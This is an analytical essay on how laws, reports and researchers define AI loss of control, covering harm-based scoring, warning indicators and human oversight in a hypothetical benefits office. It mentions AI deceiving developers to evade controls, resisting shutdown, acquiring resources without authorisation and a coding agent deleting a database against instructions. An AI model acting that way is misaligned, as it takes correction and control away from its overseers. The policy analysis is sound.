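All these definitions concern control over a machine. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* is more interested in whether people can get what they want, so its broader definition requires them to set plausibly attainable goals and achieve them reliably. The goals mustn't be a foregone conclusion, so nobody controls the sunrise by wanting it to happen. Nor does a lottery winner control the draw, because luck isn't reliable. Control in this sense has four aspects:

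- People can set goals and change them when circumstances change.
- They have a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention.
- The loop has requisite variety, so it can cope with the disturbances it meets.
- The goals of the people and systems doing the work agree sufficiently with the overall goal.

The paper gives the example of a delivery company. The company sets routes, schedules and bonuses so that drivers deliver parcels on time, but it doesn't steer the trucks itself. Suppose it counts a parcel as delivered when the driver scans it at the right address. A dishonest driver could scan the parcel there, collect the bonus and keep the parcel. The company would have a working loop, but its goals would conflict with the driver's.

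The last two aspects can also conflict. Strict rules keep drivers' actions in line with the company's goals but leave drivers fewer ways to deal with a closed road. Tighter control over each driver can therefore reduce the company's control over whether the parcels arrive.

The definition makes control relative to a person or group and to a particular goal. If a benefits manager's goal is to process 100 claims a week with one officer, the manager is in control, even with 15 wrong refusals. Parliament has less control over the same office if its goal is to pay everyone who is entitled. An inspector therefore can't use the definition until somebody has chosen the goal.

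The inspector would also need a threshold. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* leaves what counts as "plausible" and "reliable" to the context and to whoever sets the goals, and gives 95% uptime for a piece of equipment as one possible target. It also accepts that people lose control all the time, for instance when they miss a train. Such a broad definition is useful for finding weaknesses, but it would be a poor trigger for emergency powers or heavy fines unless a law added some measure of harm.

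### Finding where control can fail

Safety engineers already have methods for working from a broad idea of control to specific faults. One of them is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures to keep a system within agreed safety limits. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* adapts it to AI. The analysis has four steps, which could work as follows in the benefits office:

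1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. One loss is that an entitled claimant can't pay the rent, and the hazard is that the system sends out wrong refusals.
2. Draw the control structure. The manager can pause the system and learns about its errors from the officer and from appeals.
3. Look for unsafe control actions. The manager might fail to pause a faulty system, pause a sound one just before payments are due, pause a faulty one after the letters have gone out, or restart it before engineers have fixed it.
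4. Trace the reasons. The manager may not know about the fault, may have an outdated idea of how the software works, or may have a pause button that doesn't work. The manager may also know everything and still not act, because the office has come to depend on the system.

The fourth step is particularly useful because it treats dependence, delay and mistaken beliefs, as well as technical faults, as causes of lost control. It can also reveal systems that are unsafe even though each part works as intended. For instance, the software may send uncertain cases to the officer, as designed, but faster than the officer can read them.

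Control can also weaken long before anything goes wrong. After a year without a serious complaint, an office might cut its checks because they seem unnecessary, although it may just have been lucky. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* recommends regular audits and formal procedures for managing changes, so that an organisation notices such weaknesses before an incident exposes them.

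The evidence that the adapted method works for AI is still limited. The demonstration is a hypothetical case in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to search chat messages for bomb threats. The adaptation covers one simple arrangement, in which people control a system containing AI while it operates. It leaves out groups of interacting AI agents and systems that modify their own training, and it isn't guaranteed to find every hazard. Whether the method could work for AI far more capable than people is an open question.

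STPA also begins with a list of unacceptable losses and safety limits, and different groups may want different lists. A benefits ministry might include overpayments, while a claimants' association might include long delays. Engineers can use the analysis to show how either loss could happen, but they can't decide which losses belong on the list.

### Obedience without control, and control without commands

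People often say they are in control even when they aren't giving commands. A shepherd with a good dog controls the flock without directing each sheep, and a householder may control the temperature at home without touching the thermostat all winter. Both can see whether things are going as they want and step in if they aren't. Sheridan's supervisory control and the broad definition in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* fit this usage well.

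A definition based on obedience alone fits the ordinary meaning of control badly. The benefits system might stop every time somebody presses the stop button, but stopping it would give the office 50 hours of extra work a week, so the manager never presses the button. Most people would hesitate to say that this manager controls the system. Carey and Everitt's caution condition addresses the problem if stopping would leave people worse off than the neutral level, but an inspector who tested only the button would miss the problem.

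Machines that obey their users can also cause other people to lose control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes courts being swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. The judges would lose control over their work, even though no AI system would have gained control over them. Every system that produced the evidence might have obeyed its user perfectly, and a better off switch wouldn't help the judges.

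The formal definitions also take the identity of the controller as given, so under them a machine that obeys a thief is as obedient as one that obeys its owner. Carey and Everitt recognise that designers may have to limit users' control to prevent harmful requests. They suggest that a democratic process might be a better source of instructions, but note that it could also produce inappropriate ones. In the benefits office, the supplier might be able to stop the system remotely while the manager can't. An inspector therefore has to establish who can give the stop command, and whether that person is entitled to, before testing whether the system obeys it.

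## Definition of loss of control by harm and recoverability

Several governments and research groups define loss of control partly by the harm it does and by whether people can recover from it, because testing whether a model obeys a stop command measures neither. If a model ignores the command, an engineer may still be able to stop it by unplugging a server, or nobody may be able to.

### Seven wordings

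The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This wording mentions neither harm nor recoverability. Developers can follow the Code or show another way that they comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the AI Act duties that the Code covers from 2 August 2026.

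The International AI Safety Report, which a large panel of experts writes for governments, defines loss of control more narrowly. Its 2025 edition requires that general-purpose AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control" and that there is no clear path to regaining control. The 2026 edition keeps both conditions. The word "anyone" excludes cases such as a stolen model that the thief can control but the developer cannot.

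California's law on frontier AI counts loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Governor Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The legislature was worried about loss of control as a catastrophic risk, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes, but the statute doesn't define the phrase. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the list of critical safety incidents, including loss of control, that developers must report to the state's emergency-services office.

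Another item on the list requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts incident reports from public-records law, so outsiders may learn little about how developers interpret these items.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 didn't use the phrase "loss of control". Its nearest equivalent was a model autonomously doing something other than what a user requested, in a way that gives demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

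Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, and Congress does not appear to have passed it. The bill would have the Department of Energy evaluate the likelihood of loss-of-control scenarios, defined as those in which an AI system behaves contrary to its instructions, breaks operators' rules, alters safety constraints without authorisation, exceeds its intended scope, pursues unintended goals, subverts oversight or shutdown, or "otherwise" behaves unpredictably in a way that is harmful to humanity. Read literally, this definition covers an assistant that reformats a spreadsheet after its user told it not to. A court might infer from "otherwise" that the earlier behaviours must also be harmful to humanity, but the text doesn't make this clear.

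An emergency-preparedness report for RAND (Somani and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), defines it as a hypothetical state in which an AI system has diverged so far from its authorised constraints that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert unwanted outcomes.

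| Wording | Who loses control, and of what | How far it must go | Can people regain control? | Must harm occur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Humans, of a model | They can't reliably direct, modify or shut it down | Not addressed | No |
| International AI Safety Report | Everyone, of one or more general-purpose systems | The systems operate outside anyone's control | There is no clear path | No |
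| California's SB 53 | Not stated, of a frontier model | Not stated | Not addressed | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, June 2025 version | The user, of a frontier model | The model acts autonomously, other than as requested | Not addressed | No, but the risk of critical harm must have risen |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Designers or operators, of an AI system | Any one item on the list | Not addressed | Clearly only under the last item |
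| RAND | Human overseers, of an autonomous general-purpose AI | Oversight fails to constrain it adequately | Not addressed | Unintended consequences, potentially catastrophic |
| IST | The operator, of an AI system | The operator can't prevent or constrain outcomes | No | Undesired outcomes, with no minimum |

### What harm and recovery add

These differences partly reflect the purpose of each text. Developers use the EU Code to assess a model before anything goes wrong, so a definition that required casualties would be useless to them. California's definition has to describe an event that a developer can recognise and report.

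Injury is the easiest part of any of these definitions to verify, but it doesn't establish that control was lost. If a frontier model used in a hospital ignored a nurse's correction once and a patient died, the death would be certain, but California's statute doesn't settle whether one ignored correction is a loss of control. A harm requirement also excludes near misses. If a model ran for a month on servers that its developer couldn't reach but hurt nobody, that would not be a reportable loss of control.

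Recoverability is harder to verify because it depends on what people know at the time. On Monday, engineers may see no path to regaining control, then find one on Friday. Under the Safety Report's wording, control was arguably lost on Monday, but an inspector arriving the following week could conclude that a path had existed all along.

Loss of control also depends on what people are supposed to recover. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues refer to reverting unwanted outcomes in their summary, but to returning the system to a previous safe state in their introduction. If an AI agent deletes a database that has no backup, its operator can restore the agent in minutes but can never recover the data. The operator has lost control permanently under the summary's wording, but hardly at all under the introduction's.

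Older industries offer little help in defining "loss of control" for AI. In aviation, the phrase can mean that an aircraft has departed from its intended flight path, which pilots can often correct. In the nuclear industry, it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a lost radioactive source. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed these uses for *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They found that the meaning varied even within a single industry, and that none of these industries had yet faced a machine that might itself cause the loss of control.

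### From 130 works to 12 scenarios

The Playbook is the most detailed attempt to put numbers on harm and recoverability. Stix and colleagues worried that without a usable definition, policymakers would raise the alarm over trivial failures and miss real warnings. They tried to find out how serious an event researchers have in mind when they describe a loss of control, and narrowed the literature in three steps:

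- They reviewed 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies, and looked for scenarios, meaning passages that explain in detail how an AI system could bring about some outcome.
- They kept scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions: those of the EU Code, the International AI Safety Report, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities. This left 40.
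- They kept those concrete enough for an estimate of economic cost. This left 12, half of which they could match to existing estimates. They made their own rough calculations for the others.

They wanted to place each scenario on two axes, severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). Interrupting the harm means preventing further unintended actions by the AI system and halting the harmful process it has already started. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall without standing the fallen ones up again, so persistence doesn't measure whether anyone can repair the damage.

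Both axes run from 0 to 100, and cost in dollars determines the score:

score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A cost of $1 scores 0 and a cost of $550 trillion scores 100. The scale is logarithmic because the costs differ so much, so each tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points.

The lower boundary comes from the US government's Strategic National Risk Assessment of 2011, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused losses of at least $1 billion. Adjusted for inflation, this is about $1.4 billion, which gives the following score:

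- log₁₀(1.4 × 10⁹) ≈ 9.146
- log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 14.740
- 100 × 9.146 / 14.740 ≈ 62

Stix and colleagues call an event below 62 a Deviation, which causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, and they place it at the top right corner of the chart. They don't regard any of the boundaries as exact.

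The table gives their cost estimates, with scores worked out from the formula.

| Scenario | Estimated cost | Basis of the estimate | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | Average of a valuation based on $50,000 a life and the world's total wealth | 100 | Strict |
| An AI releases a lethal virus | $120 trillion | 2 to 2.8 billion deaths at $50,000 each | 96 | Bounded |
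| People shut down an automated economy they depend on | $16.7 trillion | The fall in world output early in the Great Depression | 90 | Bounded |
| An AI helps terrorists make bioweapons | $14.4 trillion | Estimates for COVID-19 | 89 | Bounded |
| A security AI locks people out of critical systems | $13.3 trillion | Two hurricanes, scaled up to the whole United States | 89 | Bounded |
| Military AI systems start a regional conflict | $5.5 trillion | Estimates of lost output from a conflict over Taiwan | 86 | Bounded |
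| AI systems cause long blackouts | $2.26 trillion | 5–15% of EU and US electricity demand unmet for three months | 84 | Bounded |
| An email assistant makes people distrustful | $6.32 billion a year | Medical costs if 1% more American adults have an anxiety disorder | 66 | Bounded |
| An AI hacks financial systems | $3 billion | The scenario mentions "billions" stolen | 64 | Bounded |

(A note on the scale gives the lowest plotted cost as $30 billion, which would score 71, but the appendix has the $3 billion figure.)

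### One estimate for both axes

The scenarios rarely contained enough detail to estimate persistence separately, so Stix and colleagues used each scenario's cost estimate for both severity and persistence. All 12 scenarios therefore lie on the chart's diagonal, and the chart ranks them only by cost.

They justify this by citing evidence that long blackouts, heatwaves and recessions cost more than short ones. This shows that persistence tends to raise costs, but not that expensive events are persistent, since an earthquake can ruin a city in a minute.

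The invented benefits office shows how harm could be high while control remains easy to recover. Suppose each wrong refusal costs the claimant $5,000. The office's 15 wrong refusals a week then do $3.9 million of harm a year, which scores 45. If 1,000 offices used the same system with the same results, the harm would be $3.9 billion a year, which would score 65, above the threshold. Even then, a minister might be able to have the system switched off the same day.

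Suppose a program copies itself across the internet faster than anyone can delete it, but does only $1 million of damage. It scores 41. By cost alone, the program is a Deviation and the benefits system is a Bounded loss of control. But most people would probably say the program is the one out of control, and it fits the International AI Safety Report's definition much better.

Stix and colleagues know about this problem. They claim only that the two measures are roughly equivalent for the scenarios they plotted, and their list of open questions starts with cases in which severity and persistence diverge. For real incidents, an investigator could avoid the problem by measuring persistence as a length of time, recording both how long it took to stop the AI system from acting further and how long it took to stop the harm. These times can be very different. For example, people might switch off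 an AI system an hour after it released a virus and then face an epidemic that lasts for years.

Cost is a crude measure of severity too. A valuation of $50,000 a life is far below the roughly $10 million or more that American regulators commonly use. It also makes extinction only about 4.5 times as bad as a pandemic that kills 2 to 2.8 billion people, a difference of less than five points on the scale. Most people would consider the permanent end of humanity different in kind. Stix and colleagues chose cost because figures were available in a standard form, and they suggest that later researchers might use effects on health or wellbeing instead.

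### Where to draw the lower line

Stix and colleagues want to exclude everyday failures from the definition. On a literal reading of the EU Code, people have already lost control of AI systems, for instance when a coding agent deleted a company's database after being told to change nothing. They call such events Deviations and argue that the Code probably wasn't meant to cover them.

One of their arguments is that none of the 12 concrete scenarios costs less than $1.4 billion, which suggests that researchers reserve the term for larger events. This is weak evidence because the team chose works that discuss the implications of future AI progress, and people who write about those seldom describe small accidents. Most of the works also didn't use the phrase "loss of control", so the 12 scenarios reflect the team's classification rather than the writers' use of the term.

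The gap at the bottom is also narrow. The cost of the email scenario rests on an assumed increase of one percentage point in anxiety disorders among American adults. If the increase were 0.2 points, the cost would be about $1.3 billion and the scenario would fall below the line. (The team calls its own assumption conservative, and it counted only direct medical costs.)

Stix and colleagues' better argument is that the Code lists loss of control as a systemic risk, and systemic risks must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Deleting one database does neither. But the Code is about risks, and a small failure can be evidence of a large risk. A developer who dismissed every minor incident as a Deviation might miss a fault that would do far more damage in a power station. Stix and colleagues accept that some Deviations may be early warnings, but they leave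 open how to recognise them.

The choice of $1.4 billion is also debatable. The same American assessment used a threshold of only $100 million for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. Adjusted for inflation, that threshold would lower the line to about 55. A fixed dollar sum is also a larger share of a smaller economy. A loss of $1.4 billion is about 0.005% of annual output in the United States, but 10% in a country with an economy of $14 billion.

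California's legal definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user and contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of damage. A billion dollars of damage scores 61, almost the same as the Playbook's threshold. But California also requires developers to report a loss of control that injures one person. Even if a life is valued at $10 million, one death scores only 47, so an event that must be reported in California as a loss of control could be classed as a Deviation in the Playbook.

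### The upper end

Bounded loss of control covers harms from $1.4 billion to the edge of extinction, a range of nearly 400,000 to one. A large bank theft and the deaths of two billion people both fall into this category, though they would call for very different responses. Stix and colleagues expect later research to divide the category further.

Strict loss of control in effect means human extinction. The definition gives extinction as an example, but all four scenarios in the class end that way, and the team used the cost of extinction for each. Two of the scenarios come from writers whose main subject was disempowerment, meaning that people permanently lose the ability to determine their own future. Leonard Dung considers extinction the most likely form of disempowerment, and Joseph Carlsmith calls it one salient route, so the team could use their scenarios by assuming that everyone dies.

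If people survived but could never again influence what AI systems did, many would call that the clearest possible loss of control. It would fully fit the International AI Safety Report's wording, but the Playbook does not put a price on it. Stix and colleagues exclude disempowerment from their study because it is too uncertain, and they list how to quantify it as an open question. They also warn that extinction may be over-represented in their sample because it is so easy to price.

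The upper class of loss of control has a clear practical use. Extinction would affect every country even if only one caused it, so all governments have an interest in how the others manage the risk.

### Signs before the harm

A definition of loss of control based on harm is of limited use for prevention, because nobody can confirm that it applies until the harm has happened. Stix and colleagues wanted to set limits on AI systems' capabilities, but they found no agreement on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control or at what level. They instead recommend checking where people use a system, what it can access and what it is allowed to do.

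One example is an assistant that manages a user's email. It doesn't need internet access to answer messages, and it can archive them without having permission to delete them. If it can attach any file on the computer, it might leak confidential documents, so the user could limit it to one folder. An inspector can check these permissions before anything goes wrong. The restrictions limit what the assistant could do if control were lost, but checking them doesn't show whether control exists.

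Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrow a method from intelligence agencies, which look for signs of an attack before it comes. They list seven indicators, including deception, scheming, acquiring resources without authorisation and acting to avoid shutdown, and combine them with harm and recoverability in a scale of warning levels:

- Level 0: nobody has observed any indicator.
- Level 1: indicators appear only in research or controlled tests.
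- Level 2: several studies find the same indicator, or isolated incidents occur in real use.
- Level 3: incidents in real use form a consistent pattern, or two or more indicators occur together.
- Level 4: incidents are widespread, with three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm.
- Level 5: control mechanisms have fundamentally failed, corrections don't work, and harm occurs at scale.

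The scale also has a threshold above which people can no longer return a system to a safe state without destructive measures. This is one of the more testable ideas in the report, because an operator could rehearse a restoration and see what it would destroy. The levels are harder to apply because "widespread" and "consistent" aren't quantified and the descriptions often join conditions with "and/or". Two analysts could therefore assign different levels to the same evidence.

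Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level, but they report that all seven indicators have appeared in settings that include experiments and real deployments. This seems to rule out levels 0 and 1 as they describe them. But an indicator is only a warning sign, and they acknowledge that there is not yet hard evidence that AI could cause a loss of control.

### Active and passive loss of control

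The 2025 International AI Safety Report distinguishes between active and passive loss of control. In active loss of control, an AI system undermines human control, for example by resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Even if the system obeyed every command, the officer in the benefits office might begin to approve every refusal without reading it, and the office might later dismiss everyone who knew how to decide a claim.

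Tkeshelashvili and colleagues draw a similar line between losing control *of* AI and losing control *to* it. They illustrate the distinction with the Soviet Union, whose citizens gradually gave up control of property and speech to the party. The political system then developed in ways that nobody fully controlled, and its leaders maintained it mainly for its own sake. They consider a gradual loss of control to AI more likely than a sudden one. But their seven indicators all describe how AI systems behave, and none measures how much people have stopped checking those systems or come to depend on them.

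*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) applies the passive form of loss of control to whole societies. It argues that companies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create and pass on ideas. If AI systems took over more of these roles, institutions would have less reason to consider what people want.

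Each step might be voluntary and sensible. A company that kept human staff would lose business to one that didn't, and a government might fall behind rivals that automated faster. The effects could reinforce one another, since companies that no longer relied on workers could use their wealth to influence laws. People might eventually be unable to reverse the process, even though no AI system had disobeyed anyone or sought power.

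This possibility fits badly with a definition based on economic damage. Stix and colleagues reviewed *Gradual Disempowerment* but could not plot it. They recognise that people can lose control gradually and that it may be hard to say when they lost it. Missing data is not the only problem, because economic output could rise throughout the process and there might be no damage to price until very late. Of the 12 scenarios, the email assistant is the closest to a gradual case, but its score reflects medical bills rather than the loss of trust that the story is about.

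Other measures might work better, such as the share of income that goes to human workers, or the time an organisation would need to resume a task without AI. The benefits office could measure that time by switching its system off for a week every year. People already depend on banks and power companies they couldn't replace or run themselves, and few would say they had lost control of their lives, so somebody would still have to decide how much dependence is too much.

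## The case against a fixed technical definition

Every definition so far requires somebody to make a choice that measurement can't settle, such as what pass mark to set, which reasons count as relevant, or how much dependence on machines is acceptable. Some critics conclude that lawmakers shouldn't fix a technical definition at all. They make three arguments: that words like "control" and "meaningful" carry value judgements, that vagueness is useful in law, and that a good definition of oversight can make bad systems look respectable.

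### Words that carry approval

Calling human involvement "meaningful" expresses approval, and writers on AI often use "control" in the same way. The philosopher Sven Nyholm objects to this in *A New Control Problem?* (2022). Self-control is usually a virtue, but controlling another person is often wrong. He argues that wanting complete control over a robot becomes more troubling, at least symbolically, the more the robot resembles a human. An engineer who scores control by how much of a machine's behaviour people can dictate has already assumed that a higher score is better.

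Jacobs and Wallach called fairness an essentially contested concept. Gallie introduced the term in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) to explain why people argue endlessly about art, democracy and social justice even when they aren't merely confused or stubborn. He imagined a game like skittles with no points and no judges. One team bowls for speed and another for direction, and each team's supporters call their team "the champions" because they believe it plays best. A scoring system wouldn't end the argument, because the supporters would disagree about how many points to give for speed.

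Gallie set out seven conditions. Human oversight meets some of them better than others.

- The concept credits somebody with a valued achievement. "Effective oversight" clearly does. "Oversight" alone may not, since Gaube and colleagues allow for oversight that reduces no harm.
- The achievement has several parts, although people value it as a whole. Oversight includes catching errors, being able to stop the system and answering for the result.
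- People can reasonably rank the parts differently. A minister may care most about errors, and a claimant about whether a person read the file. Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, start somewhere else again and treat oversight as a capacity for ethical reflection that schools should cultivate in everyone.
- Changing circumstances can alter what counts as the achievement, in ways nobody can predict. Overseeing a thousand AI agents at once would have little in common with reading 100 benefit files.
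- Each side knows that others use the concept differently and has some grasp of their criteria. Scholars of oversight do, but an employer who has never heard of the debate does not.
- All sides accept the authority of some original example. For democracy, Gallie pointed to a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality. Oversight has no obvious equivalent. A lawyer may think of an official hearing a case, and an engineer of an operator watching a power station.
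- Competition between the rival uses plausibly helps to keep up or develop what the original example achieved.

The first five conditions define an essentially contested concept. Gallie added the last two to separate such concepts from confused ones, in which people use one word for two different things. Human oversight meets these two least well, so some of the dispute about it may be confusion. If a lawyer means a fair hearing and an engineer means a working shutdown procedure, they could resolve their disagreement by using two terms.

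That wouldn't end every disagreement about the hypothetical benefits office. People who agreed about the officer's powers and hit rate could still have a dispute about values, over which to improve first with a limited budget.

Marossi (2021) notes that Gallie meant his account for a few political concepts, such as democracy and justice, where a disagreement about meaning is also a disagreement about whole systems of values. Meaningful human control over killing is probably one of these concepts. Human oversight of a benefits system is less clearly one, because two people with the same politics could easily disagree about what it means.

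An essentially contested concept may still be worth defining for a limited purpose. Countries fix a voting age without settling what democracy is. Bowker (2026), in *When I say … essentially contested concept*, applies Gallie's idea to medical education, where people argue about "competence" and rarely agree. Medical schools still use examinations to decide which students pass.

Gallie himself defended endless dispute only under strict conditions. He accepted that it might frustrate the activity people were arguing about, or be too great a burden. In the benefits office, 15 claimants a week bear part of that burden while nobody can say what the office is required to do.

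The argument from values is still a good reason for whoever writes a definition to say which meaning they chose and what it leaves out. Gallie hoped that people who recognised a concept as contested would take their opponents more seriously and argue better. He also saw that they might give up on persuasion and try to crush their opponents, though he didn't think this risk counted against recognising that the concept is contested.

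### Agreement first, details later

The second argument is that a vague term can win support from parties who read it differently. This is partly why states at the UN weapons talks could support "meaningful human control". *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (Crootof, 2016) describes how one state might insist on a human in the loop, another might accept a human on the loop, and a third might treat the original programming as enough control.

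Crootof sees this looseness as a possible strength. States often find it easier to agree on a broad principle first and work out the details later. For instance, they could declare that everyone has a right to life while disagreeing about abortion and capital punishment. A phrase in ordinary language also lets campaigners, philosophers and weapon designers join the discussion. When a technology is new, a loose rule can forbid the extremes without deciding cases nobody has imagined yet.

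Adding detail to a definition often just moves the vagueness to other words. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed that operators should make informed decisions, have sufficient information and receive proper training. Crootof expects that states adopting this list would argue about what "informed", "sufficient" and "proper" mean.

A stricter definition can also do harm. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, proposed in 2014 that a commander must have full awareness of the target area and a way to call off the attack quickly. But many projectiles can't be recalled once launched, and commanders have fired at targets they couldn't see since at least the invention of the catapult. If the definition applied to every attack, it would outlaw many existing weapons. A commander might then have to send a piloted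 bomber instead of a precision-guided missile, which in many cases would put more civilians at risk.

Courts can also make good use of vagueness. The EU's top court could treat a credit score from the agency SCHUFA as a "decision" because the GDPR doesn't define the word. If the law had defined a decision as the final step in a process, SCHUFA would probably have won.

The drawback of a vague duty is that the organisation that owes it usually has to interpret it, long before a court does. The benefits office decides what "meaningful" requires, and its reading stands until a regulator or a claimant challenges it. An auditor can hardly fail the office against a standard that nobody has spelled out. A claimant who has lost the rent money and can't see how the office works is badly placed to bring the case that would clarify the law.

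One of Crootof's examples shows how vagueness can favour the party that applies the term. The laws of war forbid weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. Campaigners argued that this rule already banned anti-personnel landmines, and the United States replied that it did not ban "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves. She treats this as the kind of good-faith disagreement an imprecise rule allows. But the imprecision also let a state with such mines declare them lawful under its own reading.

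Campaigners eventually won a treaty, signed in 1997, that bans all anti-personnel mines, including smart ones. Compliance is much easier to check than under the earlier vague rule, which bound nearly every state but settled little. However, the treaty settles the question only for the states that accepted it, and the United States never joined. Whether a precise rule is better depends on whether the states that stay out are the ones whose behaviour matters most.

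Vagueness also seems more useful early on. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, explain that the details of the principle had been left open to encourage discussion and agreement. Although Moyes worked for Article 36, the group that popularised the phrase "meaningful human control", he and Roff thought it was time to say what the principle contained. Agreeing on the phrase first still hasn't led to a binding text in the weapons talks.

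### Making bad systems look respectable

The third argument is that if a definition lets an office prove it has human oversight, people may stop asking whether the office should use the system at all.

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some stress that officials are free to depart from an algorithm's advice, and some demand meaningful human input without defining "meaningful". Green finds that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies nevertheless make faulty and controversial algorithms seem acceptable. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports that he still sees a problem in reviewers having many cases and little time.

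One of his cases is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The court justified this partly by stressing that judges are free to use some parts of the assessment and reject others. That freedom doesn't show that judges can tell which parts to reject.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) uses a starker example from Michigan to show why people add human reviewers. The state's unemployment agency had a system that, without human involvement, accused people of fraud, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them never checked, and then took money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% where a person had reviewed the case.

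The reviewers may have helped a great deal, although the two sets of cases may also have differed in other ways. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a human in every finding of fraud. A process that wrongly accuses people almost half the time shouldn't be running, even if reviewers cut its error rate from 93% to 44%. Defining oversight by measured performance could distract from that problem, because the reviewers would score well for such a large reduction.

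Human oversight can also shift blame. M. C. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology, and the people who designed or bought it, at the expense of the nearest operator.

Crootof and colleagues give the example of the USS *John S. McCain*, an American destroyer that hit another ship in August 2017. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. The ship's new navigation system had been unreliable, so the captain used it in manual mode. He didn't know that this removed several safeguards and let the crew transfer the steering between stations by accident. The display showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. The Navy charged the captain with homicide. Nobody responsible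 for developing or installing the system faced any known consequences, and the Navy later spent nearly half a billion dollars on a modified version.

On paper, the captain was an excellent overseer, with training, rank and full authority over the ship. The benefits officer is open to blame in the same way. If a claimant is wrongly refused and then evicted, the office can point out that a trained person with the power to overrule the system approved the refusal.

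Both Green and the legal scholar Johann Laux respond by moving attention from the reviewer to the institution. Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants to use an algorithm must first justify using it and show evidence that any human oversight it relies on will work. The public then reviews the agency's case through a democratic process and must approve it before the agency can adopt the algorithm. This would shift the burden of proof to the agency, since at present somebody usually has to show that a system is doing harm before an agency will withdraw it.

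Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), assumes that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives. Democracies assume the same of politicians, so they constrain them with elections, courts and duties to give reasons. Laux derives six principles for human oversight from this tradition, including collective decisions and transparency. In the benefits office, this might mean that a second officer rereads a random sample of files and the office publishes the results.

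These reforms are sensible, but they need definitions too. The benefits office can't give evidence that its oversight will work until somebody defines "work", and the second officer needs to know what to look for. A public meeting might well refuse to approve the system if the office had to report that its officer catches 5 errors in 20, but would probably be reassured if the office could report only that a human reviews every file.

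The 41 policies also don't clearly support the case against defining terms, because they gave false reassurance while leaving "meaningful" undefined. A critic of definitions could fairly answer that an official certificate of effective oversight would reassure people even more. That risk is a reason to keep the decision about whether to use a system separate from any test of its reviewers.

A definition can also protect reviewers. Sterz and colleagues set sufficient knowledge of the situation as one condition for effective oversight, and the captain didn't know what manual mode did. An investigator who had to apply that condition would have found it harder to blame the captain alone.

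### Defining part of the term

Crootof and colleagues are as critical as Green of lawmakers who respond to every worry about an algorithm by adding a human, but they want lawmakers to be more specific. They argue that nobody can assess whether adding a human has helped without knowing what that person is supposed to do. They identify nine roles for the human (the AlgoSoc summary mentioned earlier gives eight). The table applies these roles to the benefits office, and its last column lists what an inspector could examine.

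| Role | What the officer is there to do | What an inspector could examine |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Overrule errors, adapt general rules to unusual cases, counter bias | Seeded errors, with results for each group |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it breaks down | A drill |
| Justificatory | Give claimants reasons | Whether the stated reasons match the file |
| Dignitary | Let claimants be judged by a person | Interviews with claimants |
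| Accountability | Answer for the decision | Whether the officer had the power, information and time to decide |
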